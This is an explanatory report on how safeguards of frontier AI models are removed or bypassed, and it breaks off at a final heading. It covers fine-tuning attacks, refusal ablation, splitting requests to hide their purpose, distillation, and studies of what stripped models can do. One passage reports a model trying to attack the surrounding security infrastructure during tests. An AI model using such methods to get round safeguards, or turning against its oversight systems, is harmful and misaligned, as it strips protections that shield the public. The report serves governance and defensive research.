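# Removing safeguards from frontier AI models: who can do it, what access it requires, and how to govern unsafeguarded systems

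## What are a model's safeguards, and when is a model without them?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. The knowledge that makes them useful to a vaccine researcher or a network administrator can also help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning everything that keeps a model from helping with dangerous requests: trained refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on who may use it. A model may lack safeguards because its developer never built them, because the developer kept a version without them for its own tests, or because outsiders altered the model after it was published. These cases differ a good deal because of what a model consists of and where each safeguard is added.

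### Weights, training and release

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a "weight", and the weights together hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or change the model.

Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, describes two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but has not yet been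 trained to behave in a particular way. Post-training then adapts the model to a use. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of data, such as X-ray images for a medical model or sample answers in the style the developer wants. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning costs far less, and anyone who holds the weights can do it.

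Some of an AI product's safeguards are in the model itself, and others are in the system built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters.

Developers release models in two broad ways. They can keep a model closed, holding the weights themselves and letting outsiders use it only through a service, or they can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. (The usual label "open source" is mostly wrong, since few developers also publish the training code and data.) Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven degrees of openness, including a closed one in which some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the service without giving them the weights. The most important fact for safeguards is that nobody can recall published weights. A hosting site can delete its own copy,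 but people will have saved others, and the developer has no way to repair those.

### The layers of protection

Developers seldom rely on a single safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists the safeguards that the forum's members, who are AI developers, use or study, along with their known limits.

The first safeguard is the choice of training data. A model trained on virology papers can probably help with virology, including harmful uses, so a developer may filter those papers out before training. Every copy of the model keeps this protection because the knowledge is missing from the weights. But filtering can also remove useful data. The Frontier Model Forum points out that data on pathogens is also used in vaccine work. A model may still combine harmless-looking material into a dangerous answer, and someone can supply the missing knowledge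 by fine-tuning the model or just pasting the information into the conversation. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering seems to work better on whole domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which changes the weights of a finished model to remove selected knowledge, though modest retraining may restore it.

The next safeguard is refusal training. A base model has no built-in tendency to refuse requests. In post-training, the developer shows it examples of refusals and rewards answers that human raters, or another AI model applying written principles, judge acceptable. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, so a downloaded copy includes it. But according to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods change surface behaviour and leave the underlying capabilities unchanged.

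Classifiers are separate models that check requests or answers and block dangerous ones. They are part of the service, not the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how the company screens for hacking. On all traffic, a small probe monitors the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. Anything that looks related to hacking goes to a language model trained to judge such conversations. The probe is separate from the model's weights, so a copy of the weights would not include it. When these classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, so a Fable 5.1 user with a hacking task gets about the performance of Opus 4.8. A firm that builds a product on an open-weight model can add its own classifiers, but a person running the model at home can leave them out.

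The service also includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests on its website.

A classifier that checks a single conversation can miss a project that the user splits into innocent-looking pieces or spreads over several accounts. Account monitoring is meant to catch this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists "offline detection and threat disruption" as a separate layer alongside refusals and classifiers, and reports that the company has given its monitors more context for high-risk users. When monitoring finds suspected misuse, the operator can end a session, pass the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, go to the police. These measures are part of the operator's service, so they don't cover a copy of the model running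 on a private machine.

One of OpenAI's safeguards depends on both the model's weights and the service that runs it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained Astra to be able to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom it has flagged as high-risk. The adjustable boundary is in the weights, but the flag comes from the service. Someone who held only the weights would control that boundary themselves, because no service would be there to flag them.

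The last kind of safeguard is a limit on who gets access. OpenAI decided to open Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. Fortune (2026) reported that the group includes the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, though OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Trusted access means giving vetted users a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic releases the same weights as two products. The general public gets Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and hacking, and vetted users get Mythos 5.1, which has some of those safeguards relaxed.

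So a download carries the first two layers, training data and refusals, and leaves behind everything that belongs to the service.

### Capability, willingness and a definition

Capability is what a model can do, and willingness is how often, and for which requests, it complies. The term "willingness" doesn't imply that the model has wishes. Filtering the training data changes capability, and refusal training changes willingness. Classifiers screen what passes between the model and the user without changing either one.

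A model's willingness to answer is hard to measure separately from its ability, because a model that refuses a test question scores no better than one that does not know the answer. In Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.1, refusals lowered the scores, so the company took several of its results from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacks refusal training. Even that version sometimes refused, and it was unreliable when it did answer. Reviewers found order-of-magnitude scaling errors, and figures for yield and dose that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic suspects that such faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the finished model.

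An unsafeguarded model is one that will use a dangerous capability for whoever asks, because someone removed its safeguards, switched them off or never built them. The model must both have the capability and be willing to use it. A small model that agrees to everything but knows no chemistry is not a chemical danger, and neither is an expert model that reliably declines. Whether a model is unsafeguarded also depends on how a particular person accesses it and what service surrounds it, so the same weights can be safeguarded in one place and unsafeguarded in another. Vetted customers of Mythos 5.1, for example, get a model without some of the inner safeguards, and the vetting is the main protection for everyone else.

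Safeguards vary in strength. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The refusal rate below which a weak safeguard counts as no safeguard is a matter of judgement, and presumably depends on how much harm one answer could do.

### Four ways to lack safeguards

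The simplest case is a model that was never given safeguards. Every base model starts this way, and if a developer publishes one unchanged, the people who download it have no safeguards to remove.

Only someone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals, by altering those weights. That person can then copy the stripped model and pass it on, and the original developer cannot repair it. The loss of classifiers and account monitoring is different because it happens at every download, without effort or ill intent.

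A developer can also switch safeguards off for a test or a vetted customer. If it turns off only the classifiers, the weights don't change, and it can turn the classifiers back on. Helpful-only models are hard to place in this scheme. Anthropic describes its own in one place as a version from the training process that includes no safeguards, and in another as a snapshot with the safeguards removed. Either way, the developer keeps control of the model, which it can't do with a stripped model on the open internet.

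In a bypass, a user gets past the safeguards for one conversation with a jailbreak, but the safeguards remain in place for the next. Jailbreaks are common, and Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The developer of a closed model can keep patching it. A bypass would come close to a removal if a single jailbreak worked for almost everything and anyone could find it. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's existing means, how many different tasks they work on, how much labour it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain them. The company says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, and that it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

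### Three hard cases

By the definition, a model that refuses biology requests but helps with hacking is safeguarded for biology and unsafeguarded for hacking. An average refusal rate would hide that difference. Developers also treat the fields separately. Anthropic relaxes its life-science safeguards through one verification programme and plans to relax its hacking safeguards through another. The fields may have to be narrower still. Fable 5.1 will search source code for vulnerabilities for any user, on the reasoning that defenders are the ones who usually have the source. Its classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic regards as more often an attacker's technique. Searching source code for everyone does not by itself make a model unsafeguarded for hacking as a whole. Somebody has to decide which capabilities count as dangerous, and another developer could reasonably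 choose differently.

A closed model with its classifiers off and its refusal training intact is harder to classify. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 inconsistently, calling it "the same model with more permissive safeguards" in its summary and stating some pages later that it has no safeguards. The test results are also mixed. With the safeguards off, the model built a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser, so its trained refusals can hardly have hindered it. Yet Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as recent Claude models did, and in biology, as already noted, it refused often enough to spoil some of the tests.

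How much protection remains without the classifiers thus depends on the model's training, and only testing in the relevant field can measure it. An OpenAI comparison offers related evidence, though it concerns what models attempt unasked rather than what they do for a malicious user. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they would target the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra, with safeguards that only observed, never did. "Safeguards off" described both models about equally well, so it was of very little use in predicting how each would behave.

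The model built the Firefox exploits as an exercise in a test container with no victim, so it might still refuse a user who announced a crime. The last hard case is a model that refuses only when the user states a harmful purpose. Purpose does matter. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about the weak points of national biothreat response strategies, which a health official and an attacker could ask in the same words. But the model cannot check who is asking, and by Anthropic's own assessment, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. "Whoever asks" therefore has to include people who lie. A model that gives the complete dangerous answer as soon as the user leaves out the motive is unsafeguarded in that field, because its refusals stop only people who are candid or careless enough to state a harmful purpose.

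A fair test of a model's safeguards is to hide the purpose of a request and see what the model produces. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 with its classifiers on. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In ten sessions the testers got further by asking for pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only after a second, weaker model supplied the steps that turned the pieces into an exploit, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as much on their own. On this evidence, testers who hid their purpose got only parts of an exploit from Fable 5.1, so the model counts as safeguarded against exploit-writing. It is much less clear whether it would still count if the second model were nearly as good as the first.

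## Who can obtain a model without safeguards, and what access does each need?

A person's access to a model mainly determines how many of its safeguards they can remove or bypass, and for how long. The four main levels of access are sending requests, fine-tuning through the developer's service, having the weights and computers that can run them, and controlling the systems that train or serve the model.

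### Four grades of access

Anyone with an account can send requests to a model. At most, they can jailbreak it one conversation at a time, and the model keeps running on the developer's machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts the model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, cut off a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. All of this depends on noticing the misuse and knowing who is behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to an AI service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

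The developer can also relax the safeguards for particular users, who still send requests the same way as everyone else. Official evaluators often get this kind of access. When the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared the hacking skills of several models in 2026, they tested the closed American ones with the safeguards around the model switched off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The developer can see such use and end it at any time.

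With fine-tuning access, a customer uploads sample conversations and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. This training can remove the copy's refusals in all later conversations, but it doesn't change other customers' models. Because the copy stays on the developer's servers, the developer can still inspect the training data, filter the copy's answers and delete the copy itself.

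Someone who holds the weights can permanently remove the refusals and run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and the developer can neither see this nor reverse it. But they also need enough hardware to run the model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？*. Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that free software now runs compressed versions of smaller models on consumer hardware.

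A person who controls the training or serving systems can turn off the classifiers, train a helpful-only version or skip refusal training. That person may also control the logs, in which case the missing safeguards will be noticed only if someone else is monitoring the systems. Developers routinely reduce or remove safeguards for tests. OpenAI itself was running a highly capable internal research model and several others "under reduced safeguards" in hacking evaluations when the models got onto the internet and into other organisations' systems.

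### Who has which access

The table applies these grades to the people and organisations most likely to obtain an unsafeguarded model. The money and skill entries are rough because few of these routes have a published price.

| Who | Access | Money | Skill | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Control of training or serving systems, depending on the job | None of their own | Ordinary engineering skill for someone in the right job | Managers, security staff, colleagues who can read the logs |
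| Official evaluators | Requests to a version with some safeguards off | Staff time and computing for the tests | Specialist knowledge of the field they test | The developer, or the government that employs them |
| Vetted partners | Requests to a version with fewer safeguards | The price of the service | Enough to pass the vetting and use the answers | The developer |
| Government customers | Usually requests, on terms set by contract | A contract | Little beyond ordinary use | The developer, courts, legislatures |
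| Fine-tuning customers | Fine-tuning through the service | From a few cents upward | Preparing a suitable set of examples | The developer |
| People who download open weights | The weights and a computer | The download is free; hardware ranges from a home computer to a rack of servers | Modest, and less if somebody else has already stripped the model | Hosting sites, before the download; hardly anyone afterwards |
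| Inference providers | The weights and their own serving systems | Data-centre machines | Professional engineering | Regulators, the owners of rented machines, and the developer if it licensed the weights |
| Thieves | Stolen weights and computers, or just a stolen account | Little for an account; a large operation for well-guarded weights | Low for an account, high for weights | The developer's security team, the police |
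| Developers who train a model with few safeguards | Control of their own systems | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | A full research team | Their own government, chip suppliers |

The developer has some way to intervene with staff, evaluators, partners and all customers, but none with a rival company or anyone who has downloaded or stolen the weights. Someone who steals an account still faces the same safeguards as any other user, and the developer can cancel the account.

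An inference provider that runs an open-weight model decides which classifiers to add, and may add none. Cloud companies also sell access to closed models, and for these the developer's contract can require safeguards.

### Fine-tuning services for closed models

Businesses use fine-tuning services for ordinary purposes, such as getting a model to answer in the style of their help desk. But this fine-tuning can also undo the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

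The early experiments were cheap. According to Gomes, Qi and colleagues (2024) compromised the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a customer could weaken them by accident. Zhan and colleagues also removed a closed model's refusal training through its developer's fine-tuning service, according to Toh and Jain.

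*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered for fine-tuning (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro), along with an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The benchmark contained harmful requests in six categories, and another AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal and, if not, how specific and convincing it was. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, they refused very few, and every model scored over 80%. The researchers tried more than 30 versions of the attack, and at least one version worked on every request in the benchmark.

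A high score on this benchmark does not show that the answers would work. The judge was a language model, and the researchers found that it could score answers too highly. One altered model scored over 93% although its answers had become much worse. For this reason, the researchers read samples of the answers behind their main results, and found them mostly detailed. They also thought that the models of early 2025 could cause harm, but not yet harm very different from what people could cause without AI. The study is therefore strong evidence that refusals can be removed, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the resulting models are.

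At that time OpenAI and Anthropic screened the data that customers uploaded, while Google did not block harmful data before training. Anthropic's screen stopped an approach that had got past OpenAI's, but Murphy and colleagues found a way around both. They wrote that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attacks on all three closed models, although they knew of no method that would guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks. The result is embarrassing for the companies because their own service was the obvious place for such a filter.

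These were the checks in February 2025, and the companies may well have tightened them since. Toh and Jain wrote in September 2026 that a provider can detect and revoke an attack made through its fine-tuning service, but in the 2025 tests three providers did not. The choice of which models to open for fine-tuning probably matters as much as any screen. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in its family, so a customer who removed its safeguards still didn't have Anthropic's best model.

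Gomes concludes from the fine-tuning results that restrictions on open weights are misdirected, because closed models with a fine-tuning service have the same weakness. Toh and Jain reply, in effect, that the attack is far cheaper and irreversible when the weights are public. The published prices don't support the claim that it is cheaper. Qi and colleagues paid cents to alter a closed model, while the open-weight attack that Toh and Jain cite cost up to $200, though on a different and probably harder model to train. But Toh and Jain are right about irreversibility, since a company can delete altered copies only from its own servers, and that is enough to answer Gomes.

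### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Someone who can only send requests to a closed model may also be able to use its answers to train a new model whose weights they hold. The student's weights differ from the teacher's, and it may acquire only some of the teacher's abilities, but its developer decides which safeguards to add.

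Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It does not sell Claude in China, and said the laboratories reached it through resellers. It traced the traffic to them using IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

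Anthropic's counts rose over the year. Its September report attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese company Alibaba, over 23 million to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. The company also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work.

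The US government also accused Moonshot. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reported that in July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the company had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) from American models since at least late 2024. At the end of September OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of using prompts to expose its models' hidden reasoning. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reported that OpenAI had found over 15,000 users sending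 similar prompts and had shut the campaign down by 28 July. OpenAI also said that nobody had broken into its systems and that it was not sure all the users belonged to one group.

China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. That defence does not depend on the accusations being false. In July, Beijing had accused American firms of training their models on Chinese models' output or data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6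 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

Anthropic's account is detailed, and OpenAI and the US agencies broadly agree with it, but outsiders have not been able to check the records. The American companies hold the logs and compete with the companies they accuse. The claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable has weaker support than the general claim. ASCII.jp counted only 15 days between Fable's release and K3's preview, and reported doubts that anyone could distil a model on that scale so quickly. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also found researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence. Anthropic's September report gives Kratsios little support. It describes how the campaigns Anthropic traced to Chinese laboratories targeted its Opus models, and mentions only one distillation case involving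 Fable or Mythos models, apparently by another company, Zhipu.

K3 sometimes called itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, measured this and found it in a significant share of answers. Training on Claude's answers would explain it, but so might stray Claude text in ordinary training data, or the forwarding that Anthropic alleges, if some of the answers really came from Claude.

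In October, The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that both Chinese companies had relied heavily on answers from Astra, OpenAI's newest model. Anthropic had said shortly before that new defences had cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90% to 99%. Sources cited by IBTimes UK said this had pushed the laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If so, one company's defences mostly lead distillers to switch to another company's model.

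### Do the teacher's safeguards leave gaps in the student?

Anthropic argued in February that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. They certainly don't keep its classifiers and account monitoring, which are part of the teacher's service. A student could learn some refusals if its training data included them, but its developer can leave them out. A developer that wanted a safe student could also add its own safeguards, so distillation doesn't always produce a model without them.

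The Decoder suggests that if classifiers block the teacher's most dangerous answers, the student may be weak in that particular field, because those answers never reach its training data. The evidence is K3's uneven performance. Moonshot claims that K3 comes close to Fable 5 in programming, but in the official tests it did far worse than the best American models at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2% on average against their 76.2%, and never achieved full control of the target, which the American models did on 20 of 41 flaws. The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so they were measuring skills that a distiller could hardly have reached through the public service.

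One of Anthropic's cases fits this explanation. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards its staff judged to be weaker. Such a gap would last only as long as every good teacher model blocked the same answers.

Anthropic's research also suggests the opposite. The company reports that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the harvested answers contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning carries over. It gives no figures for this in the September report, and it has an interest in showing that distillation is dangerous. K3's weakness at hacking also fits a wider pattern, since Chinese models have trailed American ones in this area since early 2025,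 according to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. K3 was still the best open-weight model in the test, and its developers may have trained it less on exploits.

The suggestion remains unproven, and it also assumes that Moonshot distilled Claude. A direct test would be to train two student models on the same teacher, one with the blocked answers and one without, and compare their hacking skills.

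### Training a model without safeguards from the start

A company that trains its own model can leave safeguards out from the start by skipping refusal training, or by doing so little of it that the model still helps with attacks. The result can look like Moonshot's K3, which in the official tests helped develop exploits and carry out attacks without refusing. By the definition used earlier, K3 is unsafeguarded for hacking, whatever Moonshot intended.

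The model was also capable enough for this to matter. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The UK institute judged that K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if somebody directed it and gave it initial access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real company might well have detected the attack.

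Few organisations can train such a model from scratch. According to figures Gomes collects, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China has about 15%. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the specialised chips, and many of those regions are suited to running models rather than training them. Distillation lowers the cost, but training the student model still requires chips. It is cheaper to start from a published base model and train it only to follow instructions.

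Outsiders have little control over a company that trains its own model. The American government restricts exports of the best chips to China, but Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. Gomes reports that American prosecutors separately broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. A buyer or downloader with no chips may only need to wait, because the UK institute estimated in 2026 that the leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

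## How hard is it to remove the safeguards of an open-weight model?

A downloaded model comes without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, so anyone who wants it unsafeguarded mainly has to undo its refusal training. Since 2023, researchers have been estimating how much that costs. The cost is trivial for models that fit on a single machine, while for the largest models it depends mostly on hardware. Anyone who removes the safeguards can then share the modified model with people who could not have afforded to do it themselves.

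### The first prices

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, which had undergone extensive safety training, and a model from the French company Mistral. The Llama models had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (essentially the weights, whose number is the usual measure of a model's size). The researchers used one graphics processor and a budget of less than $200. Afterwards, the 70-billion-parameter model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two test sets, and it kept its abilities on two general benchmarks.

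A year later the price was lower still. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing refusals from Meta's next 70-billion-parameter model in 45 minutes on one rented processor, for less than $2.50. Newer methods cut the time to half an hour. The 8-billion-parameter version took half an hour on a free cloud service. According to the paper, the same job had needed hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

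These prices cover computing but not the labour of the specialists who did the work. By 2026 much less of that labour was necessary. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, said in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that the job once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. Schwartz's company sells safety testing, and a cheap laptop holds only a small model, but the removal does require less skill now that free software automates it and can finish within minutes.

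### Do stripped models still work?

A low refusal rate can be misleading because removing a model's safeguards may also damage the model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways each, with 40 trial runs per attack. Other researchers had tried to harden five of these models. An automatic judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. To account for damage, the team counted a run only if the model's score on a broad exam fell by no more than a tenth.

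Even under that rule, at least one attack pushed every model above 0.74. The unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the rule and looked only for the most harmful-looking result, some models lost nearly all their knowledge. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba fell from 59% to 18% on the exam. Such a model agrees to almost anything but would be of little use to a criminal, so studies that report only refusal rates can exaggerate what an attacker gains.

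A figure like $2.50 is the cost of one successful run. An attacker may need many runs to find settings that remove the refusals without ruining the model, but 40 trials at that price would still cost only $100.

The few larger models that Hossain and colleagues tested were no better protected than smaller ones. After the same kind of fine-tuning, with 64 examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its smaller relative. The researchers used only one or two kinds of attack in these experiments and call them preliminary.

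According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers from several institutions fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with roughly a trillion parameters, in about ten hours, using under $500 of computing. K2.5 already refused far fewer weapons-related requests than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, so the researchers had fewer refusals to remove.

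### The Safety Gap Toolkit

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested how much dangerous ability refusals hold back and whether the amount grows with model size. They used Meta's Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 7, 32 and 72 billion. They removed the refusals either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by refusal ablation, which edits the weights directly and needs no training.

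The researchers measured knowledge with a public exam of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge an attacker would need. The researchers recorded which of the four options the model rated most probable, so even a model that would have refused gave a usable answer. They measured compliance with 1,111 openly dangerous requests written by a language model, 283 of them about biological weapons. An automatic judge decided whether each reply complied.

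A direct test would give the model realistic dangerous requests and check its replies against expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one would be hazardous. They therefore multiplied accuracy by compliance and called the product "effective dangerous capability". The safety gap is this product after the safeguards are removed minus its value before.

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 80% of the exam correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. The product of these rates is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. Someone then removes its safeguards, which damages it slightly, and it now complies with 90% of the requests and answers 78% of the exam correctly. The product rises to 0.78 × 0.90 = 0.70, a gap of 0.66. A smaller hypothetical model has the same compliance rates but answers only half the exam correctly, before and after. Its product rises from 0.025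 to 0.45, a gap of 0.425. This gap is smaller because the model knows less, even though its safeguards worked just as well and were removed just as completely.

The table applies this calculation to Dombrowski and colleagues' published biology results for fine-tuning on harmful examples. The products and gaps are rounded.

| Model (parameters) | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Product, before and after | Gap |
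|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.02, 0.58 | 0.01, 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.70 | 0.02, 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.78 | 0.15, 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.03, 0.80 | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.51, 0.45 | 0.74, 0.51 | 0.38, 0.23 | −0.15 |
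| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.43, 0.98 | 0.32, 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.16, 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.21, 0.92 | 0.18, 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with model size. It does widen between the smallest and largest models in each family, but not at every step. It narrows between the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters because the larger one complied with 18% of the biology requests before anyone altered it. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% from the start, and fine-tuning on harmful examples made it comply less. A model that never refused anything would have a gap of about zero however much it knew, so the product after removal is more useful than the gap for judging danger. In the Llama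 family, that product rises at every step, from 0.33 to 0.68, partly because larger models know more and partly because they comply more once their safeguards are removed.

Testing a model with its safeguards in place gives almost no warning of how dangerous it would be without them. The smallest and largest Llama models score 0.01 and 0.03 with safeguards, although they answer 57% and 85% of the biology questions correctly. A developer that tested only the safeguarded versions would miss the difference. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in Meta's or Alibaba's public documents that either company had tested these models with the refusals removed.

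The measure has weaknesses. Random guessing would get a quarter of the exam right, so the accuracy figures overstate what the small models know. Picking the right option is also much easier than writing workable instructions, and the researchers warn that the product may be too high if models handle dangerous requests less well than exam questions. Multiplying knowledge by compliance also assumes that the two are independent. If one set of questions tested both, the model in the invented example, which knows 78% and complies with 90%, could do both on anywhere from 68% to 78% of requests. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that two families of models from 2024 are a narrow basis for a general law.

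Fine-tuning did reduce capability, though the loss hardly shows in the exam scores. When another model judged the answers to ordinary trivia questions, most of the fine-tuned Llama models scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals. Larger models lost less. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 93% to 70%, while the 405-billion-parameter model fell only from 97% to 92%. Refusal ablation did much less damage. The 8-billion-parameter model still scored 92% on the trivia questions and complied with 98% of the biology requests.

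But ablation failed on the smallest Qwen model, and the researchers could not use it to produce a good version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama. The Llama model was too large for their toolkit on the eight processors they had, so they had to write a separate set-up to fine-tune a compressed copy. The obstacle seems to have been hardware and software rather than stronger refusals.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, as Qi and colleagues had found earlier. After training on 1,000 conversations with only safe answers, many of them explicit refusals, the 405-billion-parameter Llama complied with 77% of the biology requests, up from 3%.

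### What size costs

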